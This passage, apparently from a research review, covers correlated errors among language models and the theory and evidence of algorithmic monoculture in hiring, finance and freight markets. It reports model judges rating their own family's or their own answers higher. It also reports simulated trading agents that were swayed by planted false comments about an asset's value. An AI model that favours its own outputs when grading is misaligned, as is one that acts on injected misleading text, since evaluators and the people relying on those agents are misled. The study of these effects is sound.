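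The standard models understate the chance that every assistant fails by more as the pool grows. In the earlier example with trap questions, the chance that $m$ assistants all fail is $0.1 + 0.9 \times (1/9)^m$, which can't fall below 10%. The standard models assume no such traps, so the rate they predict keeps falling towards zero. In Chen's data, prediction and observation matched for two language models and differed by a factor of about 2.5 for all 67. An earlier version of the analysis put that factor at 32 because it used a kind of correlation unsuited to right-or-wrong data.

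How often models all fail on the same question also depends on the question's format. Chen found that at least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, all the models failed on the same 10 (12.7%). Lucky guesses probably explain much of the difference, since 52 models guessing at random among four options would almost certainly include one that was right. A lucky guess raises the best score possible from choosing among the models' answers, but it doesn't help someone who can't tell which model made it.

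### Two models checking the same claims

Often there is no panel, only a second model that checks the first. The danger here is that both accept the same false claim. If both have the same error rate $p$, the earlier formula for this false agreement simplifies to

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 0.01 + 0.36 × 0.09 ≈ 4.2% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%.

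Gorbett and colleagues found those correlations within and across families in their 15 open-weight models, so choosing a checker from another family should help a little. But with the type of classifier behind those correlations, false agreement fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, and with another type it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Some of the models without relatives in the study were less accurate than average, which made the cross-family pairs look worse. Without them, false agreement was about one point lower across families with the first type of classifier and did not change with the second.

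Differences in accuracy easily outweigh a benefit of this size. Suppose someone replaces a checker that errs 10% of the time with one from another family that errs 15% of the time. The correlation falls from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement rises slightly, to 4.3%. Among the pairs Gorbett and colleagues tested, false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models matters far more than whether they belong to the same family.

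On average, disagreement between two models exposed about 40% of the mistakes made by the more accurate one. The models judged ready-made claims, and Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may overlap more when one model checks what another has written. The study did not include the commercial frontier models.

### Judges that favour similar models

A model that grades other models' work can also favour a related model. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark 39 models' written answers to exam questions, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen had scored 41% and the Llama 51%.

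The pattern extended beyond related models. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. Shared errors can explain this, because a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge and will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

Shared mistakes are a less obvious explanation when the task is to say which of two answers is better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 such judgements from four families of open models for *Who Judges Matters*. A Qwen judge might prefer Qwen's answers because they are good, so the researchers compared how different judges scored the same family's answers. Qwen's answers scored 62.0% with the Qwen judge and 54.4% on average with the other three. All four families scored higher with their own family's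 judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though no model judged its own answers.

Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. The judges gave each token of a relative's answer about twice the probability they gave to tokens from other families, and controlling for this removed 61% of the effect. The models date from 2024, and they were unreliable judges in other ways. Swapping the order of the two answers flipped the verdict in 55.4% of cases.

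Newer findings are mixed on how general the bias is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions out of eight. But *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a judge's own model family when GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 scored four systems' explanations of how neural networks work. Both judges ranked the systems in nearly the same order.

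Distillation could spread the bias between companies. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites evidence that judges prefer the outputs of student models that learned from them. If so, a company that trains a model on Claude's outputs and then uses Claude to judge that model will get scores that are too high.

### Choosing and using a second model

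Anyone who relies on several models should first measure how often they fail together on the task at hand, since the results above vary so much between tasks. This takes a few hundred real cases with trusted answers. For a panel, the measure is how often every model is wrong, and for a checker, it is how many of the first model's errors the second one catches. If there is no case out of 300 that every model gets wrong, the true rate at which they all fail together is probably below about 1%.

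Whether it is better to add a more accurate model or a more different one depends partly on how much the models differ in accuracy. In Chen's study, majority votes by three models of unequal quality scored on average 10 points below the best of the three on the harder of two tests. When the models were similar in accuracy, three different models beat three tries by the best one by about 2.7 points. A somewhat weaker model can still help if the stronger ones are redundant. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with lower-ranked ones, which made the panels more diverse and raised their accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. More elaborate voting rules seem less useful. Hossain and colleagues built a program to choose the best rule for each of eight fact-checking datasets, and it chose a plain majority every time.

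An answer is more likely to be right when models agree on it, but they can all be wrong together. When Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the majority's answer when they disagreed. Reviewing only the disputed cases, which made up two thirds of the total, would have caught about 90% of the panel's errors but missed all the unanimous ones. A reviewer should therefore also check a random sample of the unanimous answers. A single model's agreement with itself can be even weaker evidence. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a graduate-level science question in at least 80% of its tries, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

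Contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when nobody has trusted answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, because at least one of the claims must be false. Counting these cases gives only a minimum, because it misses errors that two models share without contradicting themselves, as when both say that 61 is larger than 72 and deny that it is smaller.

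## When a shared algorithm harms people: the theory of monoculture

The theory of algorithmic monoculture deals with institutions that use the same algorithms to make decisions about people. Someone who consults two language models can compare their answers and ignore both, but a job applicant can't do this when two employers run her CV through the same program, and she usually never learns the result. Researchers have developed the theory mainly for hiring, and they disagree about whether a shared algorithm harms employers, applicants or neither group in particular.

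### How a better algorithm can leave both employers worse off

In the basic model of Kleinberg and Raghavan, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool.

1. Each firm chooses between its own recruiter and an outside vendor's algorithm. Either one ranks all the candidates, with some mistakes. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes, but firms that choose it get the same ranking, while the two recruiters err independently.
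2. Chance decides which firm hires first.
3. That firm hires the candidate at the top of its ranking. The other firm then hires the highest candidate on its own ranking who is still available.

Suppose there are three candidates. Ana is worth 200 to either firm, Ben 100 and Carl nothing. In the Mallows model of ranking errors, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed number, so the correct ranking is the most likely one. That number is 2 for a recruiter, who ranks Ana first 57% of the time, and 2.2 for the algorithm, which ranks her first 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person each firm hires.

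| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 124.1 | 122.7 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 128.2 | 123.9 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it and get 123.9 each. If both had kept their recruiters, they would have gotten 124.1 each.

The firms lose most when Ana is left without a job. The algorithm ranks her last 12.4% of the time, and when it does, both firms miss her. A single recruiter ranks her last more often, 14.3% of the time, but two recruiters leave her out only 11.6% of the time, because one often picks her when the other misses her.

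The general proof starts from an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it has no preference between the algorithm and its own recruiter. Write $W_{AA}$ for the total value of the two hires when both firms use the algorithm and $W_{HH}$ for the total when both use recruiters. Let $U_H$ be the value of a recruiter's pick when hiring first, and let $U_{AH}$ and $U_{HH}$ be the value of a recruiter's pick when hiring second, after an algorithm or after another recruiter. Then

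$$W_{AA} = U_H + U_{AH} < U_H + U_{HH} = W_{HH}.$$

The first equality holds because the firm is indifferent. The inequality holds because a more accurate rival takes better people and leaves worse ones. If the algorithm is made very slightly better, each firm strictly prefers it, but the total is still lower.

The argument needs two conditions. First, a firm that hires second must do better, on average, after a less accurate rival. Second, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either must be better, on average, than the second candidate on the same ranking. The second condition gives the firm that hires second a reason to prefer a fresh ranking to an equally accurate shared one. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the Mallows model always meets both conditions. Ranking candidates by their true value plus normally distributed noise also meets them,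 at least with three candidates. But with 15 candidates and a kind of noise that produces large errors more often, they found cases in which a firm does better by sharing its rival's ranking. Under another standard model of ranking, the Plackett-Luce model, sharing makes no difference.

Even where the effect exists, it can be small. In the example with Ana, both firms adopt the algorithm and lose by it only if its factor lies between about 2.14 and 2.22. The firms would not both adopt a worse algorithm, and both would gain from a better one. The loss is also only 0.2%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4%, and another, with three firms, in which the average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. But if some candidates cost more in wages than they produce, the total can fall from positive to negative.

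In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that when any number of firms choose freely among shared and private rankings, the people they hire are worth in total at least half as much as under the best possible choice of rankings. (This is Robert Kleinberg. Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) If rivals have already hired people who account for half the value of the best choice, the market has secured that half. Otherwise, at least half of that value lies in people still available to the firms that would hire them under the best choice, and those firms could gain by switching rankings.

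They call this guarantee reassuring, which seems too strong because it allows the loss of half the value. Still, the case they built to reach the limit is contrived, with $2^n$ candidates for $n$ firms and only two candidates worth anything. A more practical worry is that the guarantee requires every source to be more likely to rank the better of any two candidates higher than lower. A source with a strong prejudice doesn't meet this requirement. If a source can be up to twice as likely to rank two candidates in the wrong order as in the right one, the limit on the loss rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 5. With no restriction on prejudice, the loss can grow with the number of firms.

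Firms can also use a shared ranking more cleverly than these models assume. If every firm interviews the same few people at the top, most will lose them to a rival, and a firm could do better by interviewing someone further down. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) found that firms that take this into account can do much better as a group than those that just follow the algorithm.

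### Being rejected everywhere

The harm discussed so far falls on employers. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) looked at applicants instead. They use the term "outcome homogenization" for cases where a person gets a bad result from every decision-maker she deals with.

If 10,000 qualified applicants all apply to the same five firms, and each firm wrongly rejects 20% of them, the firms make 10,000 wrongful rejections in total, however these are distributed among the applicants.

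| Wrongful rejections per person | People, if the firms err independently | People, if the firms share one algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,277 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 3 | 512 | 0 |
| 4 | 64 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2,000 |

If the firms make independent errors, two thirds of the applicants are wrongly rejected at least once, but only about 3 people are wrongly rejected by every firm. If the firms all use one algorithm, 2,000 people are wrongly rejected by every firm and the other 8,000 by none. An audit of any single firm would find the same 20% rate of wrongful rejection in both cases.

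Bommasani and colleagues measure the difference by dividing the share of people whom every firm fails by the share expected from the firms' separate failure rates. The ratio is 0.2/0.2⁵ = 625 for the shared algorithm and 1 for independent firms. It is hard to compare between markets because it depends on the number of firms. With only two firms, the same shared algorithm would score 0.2/0.2² = 5. The ratio also treats every applicant as equally easy to assess, so some of the excess may come from unusual CVs that any assessor would misread, which is the problem Jo and colleagues raised about exam questions.

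Human recruiters can also homogenize outcomes if they look for the same things or share the same prejudices, but their criteria and prejudices vary. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview, so an applicant who faced prejudice at one firm had a fair chance of avoiding it at the next.

They also tested whether algorithms that share components, without being identical, fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more homogeneous on three datasets. Building on the same pretrained model had mixed effects, which surprised them. The effects depended heavily on how developers adapted the model, and training only a simple final layer on top of it gave more homogeneous outcomes than adjusting the whole model.

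*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that the 2,000 have a better complaint than people with one rejection each, even though the number of errors is the same, because the 2,000 can't go elsewhere. If one manager throws out every CV in a certain font, a rejected applicant can still apply to other employers, but if every employer in the field does it, a silly rule bars her from a whole range of opportunities. The paper applies this argument to different algorithms built on the same data as well as to a single algorithm.

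Hedden and Raghavan mention a real case from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Kyle Behm was rejected for job after job. He eventually learned that all the firms were using the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

In a later manuscript, which Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel bases the complaint on contractualism, the view that a system is wrong if those it burdens could reasonably reject it. She argues that people whom every employer screens out could reasonably reject monoculture if a cheap alternative would leave fewer people screened out everywhere. An alternative that only changed who was screened out would not count. Whether a suitable alternative exists depends on how many jobs there are.

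### When the number of jobs is fixed

In the five-firm example, independent firms made at least one offer to all but 3 of 10,000 people, which is possible only if there are jobs for nearly everyone. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) fixes the number of jobs, and this changes the results considerably.

In their model, every firm wants the applicants with the highest true value but sees only a score, which is that value plus random noise. All firms see the same score under monoculture, while under polyculture each firm assesses applicants separately and sees its own score. Firms make offers to everyone above a cutoff, which is set so that they exactly fill their jobs, and applicants take the offer they like best. Since there are fewer jobs than applicants and every job is filled, the same number of people get work either way. Separate scores give an applicant more chances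 to score high, so the cutoff has to be higher under polyculture.

One of their set-ups has 25 firms and jobs for half the applicants. True values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and noise is spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. If the pool is large, the chances are as follows.

| Applicant's true rank | Any job, shared score | Any job, separate scores | First-choice job, shared score | First-choice job, separate scores |
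|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40th percentile | 40% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 60th percentile | 60% | 98% | 60% | 14% |
| 90th percentile | 90% | Almost 100% | 90% | 44% |

When employers share a score, anyone who gets one offer gets them all and takes her favourite job. Applicants as a group therefore do better under monoculture, measured by how much they like the jobs they get. An applicant at the 60th percentile faces a trade-off between a good chance of the job she wants most and near certainty of some job.

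Firms do better with separate scores, because they end up with almost exactly the best half of the applicants. Each firm is no better a judge than before, but with 25 tries, a strong applicant's best score nearly always beats a weaker applicant's best score. However, Hedden and Raghavan cite a later result by Peng and Garg that if wildly wrong scores are common enough, independent firms end up hiring more or less at random.

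Extra applications help only when firms score applicants separately, because under a shared score each application gets the same number. Monoculture is therefore fairer to people who can't afford many applications. American college applications can cost up to $100 each, and Peng and Garg report that students who sent 15 or more through one common system were 2.5 times as likely as others to have gone to a private high school.

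### Whether monoculture excludes more people

Hedden and Raghavan build on this model to defend monoculture. They study its extreme form, in which all firms hire from one complete ranking with no human review. They reason that if this form is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too.

They dispute the claim that a candidate rejected by one firm will be rejected by all. The first firm hires the top person on the shared list, the next firm hires the second, and so on until the jobs run out. With 90 jobs and 100 candidates, 10 people are left without a job under any system.

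Whether monoculture or polyculture is more likely to shut out a whole group, such as applicants of one race or sex, depends on the algorithms. One shared algorithm could easily rank a whole group in the bottom 10, while 90 separate algorithms are unlikely to agree on that. But under polyculture a person can end up with nothing without being ranked last by anyone. She could come second on all 90 lists and lose to a different candidate at each firm. If every available algorithm has an extreme bias against some group, monoculture is certain to shut one out and polyculture might not. If none has such a bias, only polyculture could shut out a whole group, by bad luck. Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to think either assumption more realistic. They add that discrimination should be easier to find when one ranking determines every outcome.

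Creel cares about who gets past the screening program to a human reader, and counts applicants who don't as having had no chance. Hedden and Raghavan compare those applicants to a sports team that misses the playoffs but had a chance when the season began. They accept that getting past the program has some value, since an interview is good practice and encouragement, but think it matters little to someone who doesn't get the job and may never learn that anyone read her CV.

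They also argue that even if fairness requires giving everyone some chance, a system that does so can be further from the ideal than one that doesn't. If two candidates deserve chances of 90% and 10%, for example, giving them 100% and 0% is closer to that than giving them 50% each.

The remaining worry is that monoculture shuts out the same people year after year, but they point out that polyculture can do this too. Suppose one firm ranks the candidates Ana, Ben, Carl and the other ranks them Carl, Ben, Ana. Ben gets no job, and he still gets none if both firms reverse their rankings the next year. If the firms had shared a single ranking and it reversed, whoever was last before would get a job. They also say that a decent algorithm will respond to recent performance and new qualifications.

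Critics have good replies to several of these points. Someone who never gets a job has no recent performance to show, and a health condition like Behm's may never change. Ben's example shows that polyculture *can* trap a person, but gives little evidence of how often it would.

The step from extreme to milder forms is also doubtful. The defence relies on firms moving down the list until they fill their jobs, but an employer whose screening program has a fixed pass mark may leave a post open instead of lowering the mark. Landlords' checks and fraud filters don't have a set number of places to fill either. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture can exclude more people where nothing limits how many decision-makers choose the same person, and give film awards as an example. They think lending resembles hiring, since banks have a certain amount to lend. For cases with no such limit, the five-firm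 example is the better guide.

Finally, who is left out matters as well as how many. In Peng and Garg's example, the applicant at the 60th percentile has a 40% chance of unemployment under the shared score and a 2% chance without it. If she ends up unemployed, she can fairly say that the shared algorithm kept her from a job she deserved, even though somebody at the 40th percentile got one instead.

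### Effort and gaming

Hedden and Raghavan say they have heard two further objections mostly in conversation. One is that monoculture takes away people's power to improve their prospects. An applicant who fails at one firm can normally learn from it and do better at the next, but she can't if every firm uses the same score. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sensible algorithm would respond to things she can change, such as her education. They also doubt that all the freedom polyculture offers is worth having, since being free to send 30 applications mostly benefits people with time and money.

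The opposite objection is that a single algorithm encourages applicants to game it, raising their scores without getting better at the job. A trick that fools one algorithm works at every firm that uses it, while real skill raises an applicant's score on any reasonable test. This favours polyculture, but not decisively, because an applicant facing many algorithms might still game one firm's thoroughly rather than improve her score a little at every firm. If firms shared an algorithm that averaged many different scores, a trick that fooled one component would help her little.

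Their example of college admissions shows how mixed the effects can be. Suppose half of all colleges accept only the SAT entrance exam and the other half accept only the ACT. If every college starts to accept both, a student who has time to study for only one exam can now apply everywhere. But a student with the energy to prepare for both loses the advantage of competing in two separate pools. Whether this shift in the rewards of effort is good depends on which students have the energy to prepare for both exams, and why they have it.

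### What a single algorithm fails to learn

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of independent information more seriously, but they offer three reasons why it may matter less than the models predict. Real assessors, human or algorithmic, don't err independently, so polyculture is less beneficial than it is in the models. Firms that could gain from independent information have a reason to seek it, which is the idea behind the factor-of-2 limit. Firms could also share an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines many separate assessments.

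They simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates to test the ensemble. Firms that shared the average of everyone's separate estimates hired the best people. Firms that kept their estimates to themselves did almost as well, and firms that shared a single estimate did noticeably worse.

The other loss is in exploration, which means trying people whose ability is uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture. If the first few recruiters scroll past somebody's profile, a hiring platform may rate the profile as low quality and stop showing it, and then the platform never gets the evidence that would correct a mistaken rating.

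Hedden and Raghavan model this with two options of unknown quality that people try one after another, each choosing whichever has the better record so far. If the better option has an early run of bad luck, everyone may abandon it for good. Under monoculture everyone shares one record, while under polyculture several groups keep separate ones. They prove that, over a long enough time, society is more likely to end up mistaken about which option is better under monoculture. Suppose a group sharing one record has a 10% chance of settling on the worse option. If five groups with separate records each run that risk independently, the chance that all five settle on the worse option is 1 in 100,000. As long as at least one group settles on the better option, an observer with access to all the data can discover which one it is.

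In hiring, firms can't all choose the same person, so they have to try more people. Polyculture still did better than monoculture in a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, both in the quality of the people hired and in how well an outside observer could identify the best ones afterwards. An ensemble clearly beat polyculture on quality and roughly matched it on what the observer could learn. The simulation lets every firm see how every hire turned out, but real employers would be unlikely to share that information. Hedden and Raghavan also note that big platforms already experiment with uncertain options, and that users with varied tastes produce some exploration by accident.

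Much of this defence depends on ensembles, and Hedden and Raghavan themselves doubt that firms could build them. An ensemble keeps the benefits of polyculture only as long as it keeps the separate assessments. To combine the judgements of a hundred hiring managers, for example, someone has to keep paying all of them, and firms buy a shared algorithm in large part to avoid that cost.

### Identical algorithms and similar ones

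Employers who use language models may not share an identical algorithm, because they can choose different companies' models or give the same model different instructions. It therefore matters which of these results still hold when algorithms are only similar.

Peng and Garg's neatest findings no longer hold exactly if two firms' scores differ even slightly. A second application is then worth something, and some people will get an offer from their second choice but not their first. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem compares a shared ranking with independent ones. They expect the harm to extend to "highly correlated evaluations", but they did not model the cases in between. The factor-of-2 limit allows any mixture of shared and private rankings but assumes that different sources err independently, so it may not hold for rival vendors whose models make similar mistakes.

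The complaint about exclusion carries over most easily. Suppose the five firms buy five different algorithms that all wrongly reject the same 10% of applicants, and each independently rejects one in nine of the rest. Every firm still rejects 20%. All five firms now reject about 1,000 people, half as many as with a single algorithm and over 300 times as many as with independent errors. The correlation between any two firms' errors is 0.44, slightly above the 0.39 that Kohli measured among nine language models acting as judges. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines data on 3 million real applicants.

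### Proposed remedies

Hedden and Raghavan mention a proposal to ban any one company's algorithm from dominating hiring or lending across a sector. The ban would stop firms from using identical algorithms but would do little about the shared blind spot in the last example.

Creel prefers randomization. Each firm would send a random few of the applicants its algorithm rejects to a human reader. If the five firms that share an algorithm each did this for 10% of their rejections, a wrongly rejected applicant would have a 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% chance of getting no reader anywhere. The number shut out would fall from 2,000 to about 1,180, or to about 475 if the firms did this for 25%. Each firm would also have to read the CVs of people its algorithm had rightly rejected, so the extra work depends on how many of those there are. When the number of jobs is fixed, everyone who gets one this way takes it from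 somebody else. Randomization might then fail Creel's own test in any one year, though the same people would be less likely to lose every time.

A firm could also favour candidates it knows little about. Some algorithms do this by ranking people on an optimistic estimate of their ability, which gives a boost to candidates whose ability is more uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study with data from a large American company in which such an algorithm selected a more demographically diverse group than algorithms that ranked people by estimated quality alone. They doubt that firms would choose to adopt it, because a firm would have to accept worse expected hires today to gain knowledge that may mostly benefit others.

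A vendor could instead give each client a different model. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied how to train several accurate models on one dataset so that they rarely all fail the same person. The simplest method is to train each model on a separate part of the data. If each of five models trained this way has a 20% chance of misjudging a certain applicant, the chance that all five misjudge her is about 0.03%. But each part has to be big enough to train a good model.

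Retraining on the *same* data with different random settings is cheaper, but it helps only if the mistake came from those settings. Cohen and colleagues proved that it works for "replicable" training methods, which usually produce the same model from different samples of data as long as the random settings stay the same. With such a method, whether the model misjudges a person depends little on the data, so each new run gives her a nearly independent chance of being judged correctly, and the probability that all the models misjudge her shrinks exponentially with their number.

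No training method can help an applicant if the data contain nothing about people like her. Suppose qualified applicants of a certain kind make up 1% of the population. A sample of 100 records has a 37% chance of including none of them, in which case every model trained on it may reject them all, however the vendor varies the training. With 500 records, that chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case the only remedy is to collect more data, although the amount needed grows only logarithmically as the acceptable chance of joint failure shrinks.

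## Evidence of system-wide effects in markets, work and knowledge

The theory of monoculture predicts what could happen when many institutions rely on similar algorithms. Evidence on whether this happens comes from three kinds of study. In simulations, models act in an artificial market or society. In laboratory experiments, people or models do controlled tasks. In observational studies, researchers look at what people did with AI in their own work or investing. Only observational studies can show that an effect has occurred in the world, but they rarely allow a comparison between one company's model and a mix of models from different companies.

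### Trading agents that share a mistake

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) begins with a laboratory experiment on models alone. Seven models responded to 64 market scenarios, and the researchers split each model's trades into two parts. One part responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, so it pushes the price toward that value. The other part, the remainder, includes everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend. As with a panel of judges, adding agents averages out only the part of the remainders that they don't share. If each remainder has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have an average correlation of $\rho$, the average remainder has a variance of at least $\rho\sigma^2$ however many agents trade.

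A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and averaging an unlimited number of these models would still have left a variance of about 0.010. Mixing the models helped because they came from several companies, but it could remove only about half of this variance.

More capable models had more highly correlated remainders. Sharing a maker made no significant difference, which Ross and colleagues take as a sign that buying from more companies won't solve the problem. But this is a weak test, because seven models form only 21 pairs and only about three of those can have shared a maker. The paper lists two models from each of four companies.

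The higher correlation also doesn't prove that better models are riskier. The risk depends on $\rho\sigma^2$, and better models may have smaller remainders. Similarly, two accurate models can share fewer errors than two weak ones, even if the accurate models' errors are more highly correlated.

The researchers then simulated a market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. The price followed the true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When only language models traded, the average price error was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. Agreement between the agents was useful here because they agreed on a price close to the true value.

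In another version, every agent read eight comments each round claiming that the asset was worth 25% to 30% less than its displayed value. When all the traders were language models, the price error rose to between five and seven times the error with random traders. 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With neutral comments, all three models' orders pushed it in the right direction 100% of the time.

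The most capable of the three models did worst, which fits the paper's title, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, and people given the same instruction might have obeyed it too. Each simulated market contained only one model, so the study didn't test whether mixing models from different companies would help. Ross and colleagues expect it wouldn't help much, because the false comments would reach every company's agents.

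*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 between agents built on the same model. The correlation may come partly from training, since preference optimization raised it by 0.24 in a small Tülu 3 model and by 0.28 in a large one.

### Mixed markets and which models trade

A mix of models protects a market only if the different models trade. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (Li and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) simulated markets with five agents from each of three companies' model families, Llama, Qwen and Mistral, and varied only the wording of the news. When a company announced layoffs in plain terms, Mistral's agents placed 17.5% of the orders. When the announcement included an explanation, Mistral's agents placed 57.4%, and the market went from 54 more sell orders than buy orders to 55 more buy orders than sell orders.

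In a larger test with six new events, adding one favourable and one unfavourable comment to the same facts shifted an average of 21% of the trading decisions from one family to another. The figure was 14% when the researchers reworded the texts. The mix of models in use stayed even throughout, so a regulator who counted them would have seen no change.

Mixing models still made trading less one-sided after one announcement. In every run, agents only bought in all-Mistral markets and only sold in all-Qwen markets, while just 4 of 30 mixed markets were that one-sided. The models were small and dated from 2024. The simulation also held prices nearly still, so it can't show whether mixing made them more accurate.

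Language models don't always follow the crowd. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes experiments in which models herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information, but also a study in which models copied analysts' ratings from their prompts. In a simulation, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found language models less prone to bank runs than a simpler kind of learning algorithm, though the language models' behaviour was varied and hard to predict.

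### Trading when ChatGPT is down

The best evidence from real markets concerns a single company's product, ChatGPT. Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) examines 21 ChatGPT outages that fell within American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. It compares trading in 2,340 stocks during each outage with trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days.

Small investors traded 5.6% less during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that some of them were using it to make trading decisions. Stocks also moved together less. The strongest common pattern explained 11.4% of the variation in returns across the market during outages, compared with 17.0% at other times. Market-wide volatility was 27.5% lower during outages, and firm-specific volatility was 12.1% lower. When ChatGPT was available, prices tended to reverse after small investors sold together, so their selling looked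 more like a shared overreaction than shared insight. The statistical evidence for this is weaker.

A 27.5% fall in market-wide volatility seems too large to come from a 6% drop in trading by small investors. News that moves the whole market affects every stock at once, so data on thousands of stocks does little to rule out a coincidence across 21 outages. The study also lacked data on individual accounts and on what investors asked ChatGPT.

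Evidence from outages can't show whether it would help if investors used models from a mix of companies. Investors who switched to a rival's model during an outage and received the same advice would have changed their trading little, but nobody knows how many switched.

### What financial regulators have said

Regulators have warned mostly about possible harms from shared models. ESRB (2025), a report by scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, examines how AI could threaten the financial system as a whole. As Ross and colleagues summarise it, institutions that adopt similar models may behave more alike, become harder to supervise and rely more on unreliable outputs.

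The warnings have become more frequent as banks have adopted the technology. Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said in September 2026 that most uses still give AI limited autonomy, but that agents are starting to gain more discretion in areas such as trading strategies. The article also reports a concern that firms relying on similar models could react in the same way.

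In a November 2026 paper, the ECB found that reliance on a few AI providers could expose institutions to shared risks even if they use the technology for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*.

Relying on the same provider and relying on similar models are separate problems. A bank that adds a second provider can keep working when the first has an outage, but it may get the same bad forecast from both. Similarity between models is also only one concern, and not always the main one. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) describes warnings from three regulatory bodies that stressed high share prices, borrowing by small investors and cyberattacks.

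### A freight market that corrects itself

When supply is limited, agents that all want the same thing can't all have it. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated 50 agents that each had a load to ship every day for 30 days. Each agent ranked three of 20 carriers, and its load went to the highest-ranked one with room. Carriers that turned away work raised their prices, and carriers that made deliveries collected ratings. The agents ran on small models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

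Models from all three companies most often ranked the same carrier first when given the same set to choose from. In the market that the paper describes in most detail, this was the cheapest of the established, highly reliable carriers, so the agents may simply have recognised a good offer. When GPT agents could see all 20 carriers, the three most popular received 79% of first choices on the first day.

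That consensus broke down as the favourite filled up and became expensive, and agents tried other carriers, including new ones without ratings. By the last five days, the top three carriers' share had fallen to 42%, compared with 18% if the agents had chosen at random. Slower price changes delayed the favourite's decline but hardly affected where it ended up, so the limit on capacity seems to have been the main cause of that decline. The average price shippers paid rose from 0.53 to 0.96 in the process, and the benefit they got from each load halved.

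Mixing the three companies' models made little difference. The top three carriers ended with 41% of first choices when the models were mixed and 46% in a larger set of runs with GPT alone, but that gap could be due to chance. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity cut the top three's share to 29% and roughly doubled the shippers' benefit.

Ezaki and colleagues seem to overstate their conclusion that what a platform displays matters more than which models its customers use. In their own results, markets with only Claude agents ended at 25% to 31% no matter how many carriers the agents could see. Using only Claude therefore spread demand about as well as showing capacity did, and better than mixing three companies' models.

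The simulation also shows that agents using identical algorithms can do much worse than agents using similar ones. When every agent used one fixed scoring rule and saw all 20 carriers, the carriers served only 23% of the loads, compared with about 90% when the agents used language models.

### Choosing differently on purpose

In the freight market, agents would have done better if each had picked a carrier that the others were likely to avoid. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in a laboratory experiment with 301 people and 16 models from several companies. Participants named an example from each of 12 categories, such as cities or colours. One group only had to give a valid answer. A second would earn a reward only if they matched an unknown partner, and a third only if they differed. The people could earn a real dollar,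 while the models were only told about a reward.

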